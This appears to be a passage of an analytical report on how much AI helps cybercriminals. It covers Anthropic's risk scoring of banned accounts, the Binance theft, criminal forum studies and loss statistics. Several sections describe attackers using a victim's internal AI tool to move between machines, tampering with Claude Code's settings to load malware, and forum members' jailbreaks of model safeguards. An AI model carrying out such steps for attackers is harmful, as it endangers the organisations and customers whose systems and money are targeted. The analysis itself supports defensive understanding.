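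Mayoral-Vilches argues that the logs make criminal uplift observable. They can show how long a session took, but not whether the user had permission or how long the same person would have taken without AI. They would also miss careful criminals, who would turn the recording off.

### What the risk score measures

Anthropic gave each of its 832 accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

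- up to 35 points for the user, based on how clear the malicious intent is, how skilled the user seems and how hard they try to avoid detection;
- up to 35 points for the model's contribution, based on how far it could enable the harm and which product the user chose, with coding agents and direct programmatic access scoring highest;
- up to 30 points for the actual or potential impact.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to notice users who had built working malware but had no known victim. Suppose such a user gets 30 points for each of the first two factors and none for impact. Multiplying would give 0, but adding gives 60, which is above both the overall average of 46.8 and the average of 56.4 for accounts that used AI to move through networks.

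That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first. But as the researchers acknowledge, the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although it got into only a handful of its targets and used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts.

The researchers attributed that score to the group's use of an agent to chain the steps together, which ATT&CK had no entry for at the time. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list new AI-enabled techniques, so later counts may capture more of this. Those counts will also be harder to compare with the first one, because Anthropic used version 18 of ATT&CK, and version 19 split "defense evasion", the largest category in Anthropic's data, into two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April.

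### Why the scores rose

In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half-year to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic describes this increase as "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

Nearly all of the rise was from the low tier to the medium tier. Verizon reported that under 1% of its 793 actors were in the high or critical tiers. A small change in the scores can also produce a large change in the share above a cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, an increase of less than 5 points in the average would be enough to produce such a change.

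Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise, but it could in principle explain all of it. Suppose 100 accounts banned in the first half-year include 34 medium-risk and 66 low-risk ones. If hackers behave the same in the second half but Anthropic catches and documents 2.5 times as many of the medium-risk accounts, the counts become 85 medium and 66 low, and the medium-risk share rises to 56%. No one outside the company knows whether detection improved that much. Anthropic has since updated its detectors to look for the riskiest behaviour, so next year's scores could rise again even if the hackers don't change.

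The researchers reply that more users, including some with little skill, were asking for help with live operations. This is reasonable, but better detectors would also find more of those users.

A move towards coding agents probably had little effect on the scores, although using one earns extra points. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, only the coding tools or only the API.

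Attackers may well have become more dangerous during a year in which the models improved, so the rise isn't meaningless. But Guru and colleagues also list growth in the number of attackers using AI among their main findings. A rising share of medium-risk accounts can't show that, because the share would rise just as much if about 60% of the low-risk users lost interest.

### Skill and uplift

Guru and colleagues also compared each user's technical skill with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was weak (r = 0.28, r² ≈ 0.08), so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's summary, the least skilled users covered about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The researchers conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model gives.

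We would expect these numbers if AI let beginners do experts' work, but they could also have other causes. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and tool use, and an expert who types terse one-line requests can look like a beginner. Such errors tend to weaken a correlation. The way accounts were selected can also weaken it. A beginner who asks for something minor is unlikely to be banned and documented in detail, so the beginners in the sample are disproportionately those who asked for something alarming.

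The rest of the score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many techniques these beginners would have managed without Claude. Even without it, a beginner could buy a single piece of malware that uses a dozen techniques they have never heard of.

### Comparing AI use with break-ins

Anthropic's data have no comparison group of attackers who didn't use AI. Verizon could attempt a rough comparison because it also collects data on actual breaches, whether or not the attackers used AI. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network that Anthropic's banned users wanted help with. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that phishing started 16% of breaches in both of the last two years. One might expect that share to have grown if AI help were making phishing much more effective.

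Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate against organisations. This is some of the better evidence on uplift from the counts, because it compares AI use with results, but it is still weak. Phishing's share of breaches could stay constant while the number of successful phishing attacks grew, if other ways of getting in grew just as fast. Exploiting software flaws did grow, to 31% of all breaches with or without AI, and it accounted for 32% of the banned users' requests for help getting in. Verizon's breach data also end in October 2025, four months before its data on Claude users do. They exclude fraud against individuals, where Verizon thinks AI-written messages could have become more successful without Verizon noticing.

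## Investigations of cryptocurrency thefts

Investigators of a theft start with how much money went missing and when, and work backwards to the people and methods, whereas an AI company starts with its own logs. For the biggest recent thefts, investigators quickly named a culprit, usually North Korea. They have established much less about whether or how the thieves used AI, despite several headlines to the contrary.

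### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. In its *Security Incident Update* the next day, Binance initially said that someone had probably compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to submit withdrawals. Binance found no sign that any private key had leaked, but the hackers didn't need one if they could get the exchange's own systems to approve the transfers.

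The FBI took two days to name a suspect in the Binance hack. On 31 October it blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group. The US cybersecurity agency CISA links the group to cryptocurrency thefts since at least 2020, according to Euronews' *FBI blames North Korea for $6.3 billion Binance crypto hack* (2026). North Korea denies the FBI's accusation.

Binance published a much fuller report on 3 November. By then, the known campaign went back to June and involved four computers instead of one laptop. Tech Times UK's *Binance's $6.3B Crypto Heist Began With a Fake Job Interview* (2026) sets out the timeline. An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered copy of another program while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets.

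In September the hackers used a genuine recruitment site to approach a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a project director at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, at least one of them by live video, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's work computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send transfers outside the normal withdrawal process.

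In the first four minutes, the hackers took 233 million XRP from five wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other coins, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still taking money nearly four hours later, while Binance was trying to lock down its systems.

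In a statement quoted by Greig, Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers also destroyed their tools and traces as they went. An AI agent working on a Binance machine would probably have left records there, which the hackers may have wiped. Any part that AI played in the break-in may never become known unless an AI company finds evidence of it in its own logs.

### Frozen money and automatic laundering

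Binance first estimated that its partners had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen money. Its 3 November report put the amount "frozen or intercepted" at $2.85 billion, or 45% of the $6.34 billion taken, which left about $3.5 billion. The FBI has since seized more than $1.2 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). Seizing coins transfers them to the government, and some of them may already have been frozen, so this amount should not be added to the $2.85 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses from its own funds.

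The thieves moved the rest of the money so fast that one could imagine they used AI. Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, and the money reached a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, reaching 12,000 wallets takes about 83 hours, which is most of the time between the theft and Greig's article on 2 November. The laundering must therefore have run day and night.

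Tom Robinson, Elliptic's co-founder, described the laundering as "on autopilot" but thought it was probably ordinary automation supervised by people, not an AI agent. Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis described procedures prepared in advance, in which money arriving in a wallet triggered the next stage. A short program with fixed rules can do this. A language model would be slower, more expensive and more likely to send money to the wrong address.

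The hackers may not have done the laundering themselves. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security firm DTEX, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers almost immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. But Elliptic and Chainalysis attribute the automation to the North Korean group. If Barnhart is right, the speed of the transfers is evidence about the launderers' software, not about how the hackers got in.

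### The suspicion that the hackers used AI

On 2 November, Bloomberg quoted security experts who thought that North Korean hackers might be using AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. Constantin (2026) summarised the Bloomberg article in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* and stated that nobody had confirmed the use of AI, although the headline presented it as fact.

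The experts pointed to the growing complexity and precision of the attacks, but money, time and talent can produce these too, as with the April thefts. They spoke the day before Binance published its report, which offered a fairly good explanation without AI: the hackers had spent five months on the operation and had years of practice. The fake recruiter was also an old tactic. In 2023, the code-sharing site GitHub warned about TraderTraitor hackers who posed as developers and recruiters, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

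In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, considered every stage of the attack conventional except the use of Binance's internal AI tool, and said "None of it required a model." Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but the judgement fits Binance's timeline.

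It's a narrower claim than it may sound, though. An attack that doesn't require a model can still go better with one. The hackers could have had a chatbot write the recruiter's messages or invent the fake company's history, and investigators would struggle to tell from the messages alone. The best witness is probably the engineer who sat through the interviews and saw the faces. But Segal points out that people in this position have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting the problem means telling their employer that they were looking for another job. (Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance.)

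With $6.34 billion at stake, even a little help from AI could be worth a lot. If, hypothetically, AI raised the group's chance of success from 10% to 12%, the expected uplift would be 2% of that sum, or about $127 million, and there would be no trace of it on Binance's computers. AI may well have made a valuable contribution, but the investigation has not produced any evidence that it did.

### Binance's own AI tool

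Binance did confirm that the hackers used its own AI, and this got a lot of attention. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) and *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) both gave the tool as much prominence as the interview. The Jerusalem Post wrote in a headline that the hackers had turned the tool "into a weapon".

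According to the published timeline, Binance's AI tool helped the hackers get from one engineer's computer to two others on 20 October. The theft nine days later relied on stolen credentials and a malicious script. The AI was therefore part of the attack, but it is misleading to suggest that it stole the money.

How much the tool mattered depends on what it was, and the news accounts call it only an internal AI tool. If it was an assistant that answers questions about the company's systems, the hackers could have used it to find their way around, but they might have learned the same things by reading internal documents for a few days. An agent with permission to change things on colleagues' machines would be much more serious. Even then, the problem may have been the permission and not the AI, since an ordinary administration program with the same access would have been just as useful to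 a thief.

Segal called this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI. Measuring the uplift requires a comparison with the same hackers attacking a Binance that had never installed the tool. This is different from the comparison used for a hacker's chatbot.

An AI company can ban an account that somebody is using to write malware, but it would have much more trouble noticing hackers who type into a victim's AI tool from a real employee's computer. In that case, the victim has to limit what the tool can reach.

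The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The closest event in Binance's timeline is from June, when an engineer tried to install an AI coding tool. Binance caught the infection, which came through a standard program that developers use to install all sorts of software. The same thing could have happened while the engineer was installing software unrelated to AI.

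AI can also fail as a defence. Coinkite, the Canadian maker of the Coldcard wallet, reviewed the wallet's software with AI tools that missed a serious flaw. Thieves exploited the flaw to steal more than $100 million in bitcoin. OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), with an AI-written summary. "Enabling" seems too strong, because the flaw existed regardless of the review. The failed review made a difference only if it replaced a better one or gave the company false confidence.

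### Google's report on fake recruiters

A Google Threat Intelligence Group report published on 16 November 2026 describes a campaign in which both the attackers and their targets used AI. According to CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026), the hackers targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. They posed as recruiters, invited employees to fake online meetings and persuaded them to run a supposed technical fix. After gaining access, they tampered with the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that starting it also let in more malware.

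Google could tell that AI had made the recruiters' profile pictures because they carried SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-generated images. A watermark is much firmer evidence of AI use than the complexity of an attack. But it shows only that the hackers used AI to make the pictures, not how much this helped them. A fake recruiter can also use a stolen photograph, and there is no way to know how many victims would have been more suspicious of one.

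The tampering with Claude Code was different because it did not depend on the model's capabilities. The hackers needed a program that staff would open during normal work, and a coding agent was one. They already had access to the company's systems and used Claude Code to get further into them.

Google tentatively linked the campaign to a group it calls Midnight Neptune. The public account doesn't include the victims' names or whether the hackers stole any cryptocurrency. Google's report also covers tools for automating attacks. CoinLab warns against combining the campaign and these tools to claim that an autonomous system stole cryptocurrency.

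### Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO

Hackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor the following week, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. It is unknown whether AI played any part in the theft.

The group took about four times as much from Binance 20 months later, after AI models had improved enormously. The larger sum doesn't necessarily mean that AI had made the group more capable, because the size of a theft depends a great deal on how much the victim keeps where thieves can reach it.

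The Bybit theft is more useful as a rough guide to what TraderTraitor could do with little help from AI. The group stole more than a billion dollars in early 2025, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now. This makes it more plausible that the group could have robbed Binance without AI, although Binance's defences may have been harder to get past.

The claims about AI are bolder for the two thefts of April 2026. The victims, Drift and KelpDAO, are decentralised finance services, which use smart contracts to do some of the work of a bank or broker. Greig reports that KelpDAO lost nearly $300 million in a theft the FBI attributes to TraderTraitor. Drift lost a similar amount.

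These claims become more definite the further the source is from the investigators. As the first section described, TRM Labs said only that the hackers appeared to have used AI. In Constantin's summary of Bloomberg's reporting on a TRM report from April, researchers suggest that AI may have helped with weeks of targeted manipulation. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), another entry with an AI-written summary, states as fact that North Korean groups used AI for social engineering, deepfakes and automated scanning, and that this led to the breaches at Drift and KelpDAO. A count of AI-enabled crimes based on a database like this will include some cases where AI use is only suspected.

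The same TRM report described face-to-face meetings between the attackers and their targets. A language model can write the messages before and after a meeting, but a person has to attend it. If the meetings won the targets' trust, then people did the hardest part of the deception, and a state can afford to pay them.

OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) makes a more definite claim about AI's role in a smaller theft that month. It reports that hackers linked to North Korea used AI-generated messages and impersonations to deceive employees of Zerion, a cryptocurrency company, and stole about $100,000. The Binance theft was more than 60,000 times as large.

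### North Koreans in remote jobs

The Binance hackers invented an employer to deceive a worker, but other North Koreans get hired by real companies under false identities. Fortune (2026) describes thousands of men trained in software development and posted to China, Russia and elsewhere, who use American identities to get remote technology jobs in the US and Europe. The security company CrowdStrike found that the scheme doubled in volume in 2025, making it the most active kind of North Korean operation it tracks.

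AI's role in this scheme is much better documented than its role in the big thefts, because some of the workers used Claude and Anthropic could read their requests. These workers seemed unable to do basic technical work without Claude (see the section on case reports). That fits poorly with Fortune's account of trained developers, but both could be true of different people if the regime has started sending out workers it would once have considered unqualified.

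In that case, AI may have helped the scheme grow. Suppose 1,000 trained workers had jobs before, and another 1,000 now have jobs they could not do without Claude. AI would then be responsible for half the workforce and, if all 2,000 workers earn the same, half the wages. But if the new workers are also trained and use Claude to save effort, as other programmers do, the regime would have received most of the money without AI.

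CrowdStrike's figure is consistent with either explanation. It is also consistent with the number of fake workers hardly changing while companies got better at spotting them. Employers that unknowingly hired North Koreans in both 2021 and 2025 may have the evidence to narrow this down. They could compare how the two groups performed in interviews and on tasks where they couldn't use AI, to see whether the later recruits were less skilled.

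### CERT-In's warning about payment fraud

The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the Indian government's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In). The warning said AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and technology companies that handle payments. Another Indian agency, the Cybercrime Coordination Centre, described the transactions as "multi-crore". A crore is ten million rupees, or very roughly $100,000, so these sums are much smaller than the Binance theft.

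The thieves were after ordinary money, but their method partly resembled the Binance theft. They altered business records or approvals, and the victim's own payment system then sent the money. CERT-In did not say who was responsible or how much the victims lost in total. Earlier that month, it had blamed a group called Crafty Falcon for a wave of AI-driven attacks on financial firms. The agency could name the AI hacking tools the group used, which is better evidence of AI's involvement than the experts had for Binance.

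CERT-In also found that AI agents had cut the time between first access and final damage "from days to a few hours" in a campaign against Indian firms. This is close to a measurement of uplift in speed, but the baseline is probably the agency's general experience of earlier attacks, not the same attackers working without AI. Some of the difference could also come from easy targets. The Coordination Centre said that the attackers got in through unpatched software and misconfigured systems, which a competent person can also exploit quickly.

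Even so, the extra speed could matter a great deal for this kind of fraud. One weakness CERT-In identified was in how victims checked changes to their records and reconciled their payments. A firm that runs these checks once a day may well miss an intruder who needs only a few hours.

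## Studies of criminal forums and markets

AI companies and theft investigators mostly see attackers who got caught and attacks that somebody noticed. Forums where criminals swap advice, advertise services and complain are another source of evidence. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB archive contains more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, going back over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched it to find out how AI had changed cybercrime.

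### Searching the archive

The researchers searched for product names such as Claude and Gemini and for broad words such as "model" and "prompt", and kept a whole thread if any post matched. They found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. These threads are not all about AI, since "model" on a romance scam forum can also mean the woman in the photographs.

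Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a program had grouped together. An open-weight language model had labelled the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About a fifth of the threads the labelling model picked had nothing to do with AI, and it almost always put the rest in the wrong category. The researchers discarded the categories, so the model's count of 106 threads in which AI helped someone overcome a barrier is not reliable evidence of uplift. The model mostly selected long discussions of vibe coding, which the researchers had told it to look for, and missed other uses of AI that were far more common in the random threads.

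The topic program found 122 topics, and the 11 about AI never reached more than 100 threads a month. The true number is higher, because the program failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads even on six boards devoted to AI.

### Skilled users and beginners

Hughes and colleagues found some signs of both scenarios from the first section (the one-person automated crime business and the more modest help with coding), but neither was widespread.

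The forums had no market for agents that set up servers, run networks of hijacked computers or cash out stolen money. The researchers would have expected one, or at least shared guides, because forum members have usually been quick to sell anything that works. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people with a good method advertise it. One forum member, discussing AI-generated influencers, thought the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to themselves.

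Chatbots saved time for forum members who could already program, though these members spent some of the saved time checking the answers. Many of the successes they described came from their day jobs and hobbies. Beginners had more trouble because they could not tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for next. When one member posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware, another replied that a security analyst could deal with this sort of thing in an hour.

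Beginners also needed AI less because they already used ready-made scripts, and many came to the forums as much to socialize as to learn.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

The clearest effects were in businesses that already relied on bulk content. Members used AI to fill websites with text that would rank well in search engines and earn advertising money, to make social media bots seem more human, and to write to more romance scam victims at once. They still described a lot of manual editing to avoid detection.

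Many forum users were not getting richer. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries kept readers from clicking through, and some romance scammers felt that they were losing victims to chatbots. Criminals' profits are a poor measure of harm here. If a spammer uses AI to publish ten times as many pages and each earns a tenth as much, the spammer's income stays the same, but other people have ten times as many of those pages to sort through.

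The researchers also found that AI companies' safeguards hindered forum members. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safety rules) were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. A determined criminal can put up with this, but it is a nuisance for anyone trying to build a large business on a model. Members could run older open-weight models without these interruptions, but those models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

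### Claude reaches the forums

The University of Edinburgh announced these results in *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* before the researchers presented them at a conference in June 2026. The headline fits the data up to December 2025 better than it fits later events.

Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and found that forum members had begun to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale in January, around the same time as legitimate programmers. The researchers still thought that only skilled people used it effectively. Members would announce software they had finished with AI, then complain that nobody would pay for it. Others reported falling prices for freelance work, and scammers sold fake access to Claude.

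This update rests on a weaker sample. The labelling model had picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, so vibe coding would appear common in the sample whatever most members were doing. A simple search for product names also showed a rapid rise in mentions of Claude in early 2026, which makes the evidence of adoption fairly convincing. How well beginners were doing with vibe coding is less certain, since people who run into trouble are more likely to ask for help.

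If AI had made coding easier for everybody, we would expect prices to fall. A malware seller who works twice as fast may earn no more than before if all rivals do too, while buyers get cheaper malware. Hughes and colleagues also worry that programmers who lose their jobs to AI will turn to crime, which would add to the harm even if AI gave each criminal no uplift.

### Where fraudsters mention AI

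Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found similar results using a different archive in *All the Pieces Matter!*. They collected 373,024 posts and comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum. They sorted the communities by the stage of fraud each mainly discusses, then searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

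| Main subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Smaller communities only partly explain the low counts on the bank and laundering boards. At the hacking board's rate, the bank board would have had about 68 mentions instead of 3, and the laundering board about 117 instead of 5. The first mention of AI on the laundering board came in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. This fits the evidence from Anthropic's cases that people still handled the cashing out.

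Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities that build up knowledge. That word seems too strong for about one post in a hundred. However, their search terms included "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" but not "AI" alone, so they would have missed someone who wrote "I used AI for this". A launderer who has a chatbot translate a message also has little reason to mention it. The table shows where people talk about AI, which is only a rough guide to where they use it.

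### The market in unrestricted models

Criminals can also buy AI services advertised as answering any question. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 of these services, whose sellers put a new interface on a commercial model or an uncensored open-weight one and charge for access. The services could produce basic attack code and phishing material. Hughes and colleagues note that all 212 ran on eight underlying services, so counting brands would have greatly exaggerated how much new capability was on sale. The *Malla* study dates from 2023 and is now out of date, because both the models and their safeguards have changed a great deal.

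*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers 163 conversations, containing 2,264 messages, from January to July 2025, before the mass adoption of Claude. The conversations came from 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The members were curious about AI but doubted that it worked well and worried about what it would do to their business and their security. Hughes and colleagues, who found much the same on open forums, report that these members mostly tried to adapt mainstream models and had very little success with purpose-built criminal ones.

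The invitation-only forums may have been further along in adopting AI, though. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes elite forums that opened AI sections, as well as posts offering help by the hour with setting up models. Dupont expected fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers would.

By June 2026 the market was busier, but its products were not obviously better. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, found that most were still repackaged models. The maker of WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, shut it down in August 2023, and other sellers have since used the name for products that share none of its code. Entry-level memberships started at a few dozen dollars, while professional systems could cost thousands. Rapid7 considered some services useful and others scams.

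It also found criminals selling stolen accounts for ordinary AI services. A buyer who can get a mainstream model this way has little reason to pay for a worse one marketed to criminals. The number of criminal chatbots on sale is therefore nearly useless for measuring uplift. Counting advertisements also doesn't show whether anyone bought the chatbots, or whether they helped those who did.

### From the laboratory to the forum

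Much of the academic work on AI and cybercrime consists of experiments in which researchers get a model to do something harmful. Hughes and colleagues argue that these experiments are a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. An experienced team with a good laboratory can get methods to work that a forum member can't. Even a method that works may cost more than an old script that does the job, or speed up a step that wasn't slowing the business down. Their example is Rowhammer, a highly complex attack on computer memory that researchers know well and criminals hardly ever use.

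The argument is a good reason not to forecast crime from laboratory success rates. But Rowhammer may be the wrong comparison for AI. Rowhammer has stayed difficult to exploit, whereas AI companies work to make their products easier to use, and forum members went from doubting AI coding tools to adopting them within about a year. Serious harm also doesn't require wide adoption, because one capable group can do a lot of damage, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did with AI agents.

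### The case that the barriers are falling

In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that three barriers had kept criminals from using AI: limited access, high costs and little incentive to change their habits. Researchers at several security companies thought all three were weakening. Open-weight models were catching up with the leading commercial ones, markets sold altered models, and hackers had become more comfortable using AI for parts of their existing work.

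The article describes two attacks, each by a lone hacker. In the first, known as JadePuffer, the hacker used agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the security company that investigated it, said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. In the second, described by the security company Sygnia, the hacker took 72 hours to carry out an attack that would normally have taken weeks.

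The Axios article and the forum study disagree partly because they cover different periods. Most of the threads that Hughes and colleagues read came from before 2026, while Axios was writing about the previous two weeks. But the added threads run to within days of the article, and the researchers still concluded that AI had not seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

The difference in populations matters more, because CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join and so leaves out state hackers, closed gangs and people who only talk in private. It is also better for ruling out common practices than rare ones. Suppose one thread in 1,000 described a successful attack by an AI agent. A random sample of 300 threads would contain no such thread about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If the 20,000 extra discussions were typical, they would contain about 20 such threads, so the researchers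 would probably have noticed. But they would miss a lone hacker who never posts, however much they read, so a few striking attacks could easily happen in the same month that most forum members were unimpressed by AI.

Security companies also make money from worried customers, as Dupont and colleagues point out, although one of the group works for a security company. This incentive probably affects which cases become news more than whether they are true. Some of the best reasons for doubt in the Axios article come from Aaron Walton, who works for the security company Expel. He also said that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models took too much expertise and computing power, which is close to what the forum researchers found. Hughes and colleagues show their own leanings when they suggest that criminals responded to AI more maturely than industry did, possibly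 because criminals have no chief executives or venture capitalists.

There is still a real disagreement about beginners. Morin's remark is a prediction, and JadePuffer is an awkward case to base it on. Walton pointed out that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack did not encrypt the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. If the address was invented, any ransom sent to it would have reached nobody. An experienced extortionist would presumably have checked the address, which a beginner might not have known to do.

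## Loss totals, complaints and industry percentages

News stories about AI and cybercrime often cite a large loss figure as support. Constantin, writing about the suspicion that North Korean hackers used AI, mentioned that North Korea was behind about 76% of cryptocurrency hack losses in the first four months of 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) gave a share of 89% for the year so far. These percentages come from TRM Labs and Chainalysis and show who took the money, but neither company sorted the thefts by whether the thieves used AI.

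### A year's losses and one theft

The 2024 and 2025 totals below are Chainalysis's, as reported in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). The 2026 figures come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, its *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* and its half-year review. Two of the totals are calculated by dividing the amount North Korea stole by its share of all losses. By 30 October, for example, it had stolen $7.4 billion, or 85% of all losses, so the total was about $8.7 billion.

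| Period | Counted by | Total stolen | North Korea's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chainalysis | $3.38 billion | 40% |
| 2025, to early December | Chainalysis | $3.41 billion | 59% |
| January to April 2026 | TRM Labs | $0.76 billion | 76% |
| January to June 2026 | TRM Labs | $0.97 billion | 66% |
| January to October 2026 | TRM Labs | $8.7 billion | 85% |

Chainalysis and TRM count different things. Chainalysis's totals include thefts from personal wallets, for example, so an apparent rise or fall between one company's figures and the other's means little. The two roughly agree on North Korea's share, which TRM put at 39% for 2024 and 64% for 2025.

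The 76% was almost entirely the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, which together took $577 million. By the end of June the share had dropped to 66%, because other thieves' smaller hacks had added up while North Korea's total hardly moved. (Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025) also gives a figure of 76%, but as North Korea's share of that year's attacks on cryptocurrency services.)

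TRM values the Binance theft at $6.36 billion, or 73% of everything stolen in 2026 up to that point. Without it, the year's total would be about $2.3 billion, and North Korea's share would be about 44% instead of 85%. Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes, so the year's losses nearly quadrupled without any change in AI.

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) compares losses of $8.74 billion in 2026 up to early November with $2.51 billion in 2025. The Binance theft accounts for the increase. Without it, the 2026 total is about $2.4 billion, slightly less than the year before. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2025 total still includes that year's largest theft, $1.5 billion from Bybit, and 2026 had two months left.

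Chainalysis's 89% figure covers 2026 up to 29 October, the day of the Binance theft. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, noted that accounts of the figure did not specify whether it included Binance. It almost certainly did. Chainalysis put North Korea's thefts from 2021 to that date at $13.24 billion, and had earlier counted $6.75 billion for all years up to 2025. Unless Chainalysis had greatly revised its earlier figures, at least $6.5 billion was therefore stolen in 2026. TRM counted only about $1 billion in North Korean thefts that year from everyone except Binance.

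If AI made the Binance theft possible, most of the year's losses would be attributable to AI. Evidence for that would have to come from the investigation of the theft rather than from the size of the total, and the investigation has so far found none.

The number of thefts is a more promising measure because one huge theft can't dominate it. TRM Labs recorded 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, compared with 83 a year earlier, and most of the increase came from small smart contract exploits. The median loss was $219,000. We would expect this pattern if AI had made small thefts easier to attempt. TRM instead attributes it to the growing number of services and contracts to attack, and its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

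Even if AI caused the increase, hackers not linked to North Korea were not yet stealing more in total. They stole about $0.6 billion in the first half of 2025 and $0.33 billion in the first half of 2026, a fall of almost half, while the number of hacks more than doubled. In 2025, by contrast, the number of incidents linked to North Korea fell by 74% while the value it stole rose by about half, according to Asia News Network.

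### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That was 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the centre's analysts tagged a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it had referred to AI. The FBI believes many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the count probably leaves out many cases. It could also wrongly include some frauds, because somebody who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI even if the fraudsters never used it.

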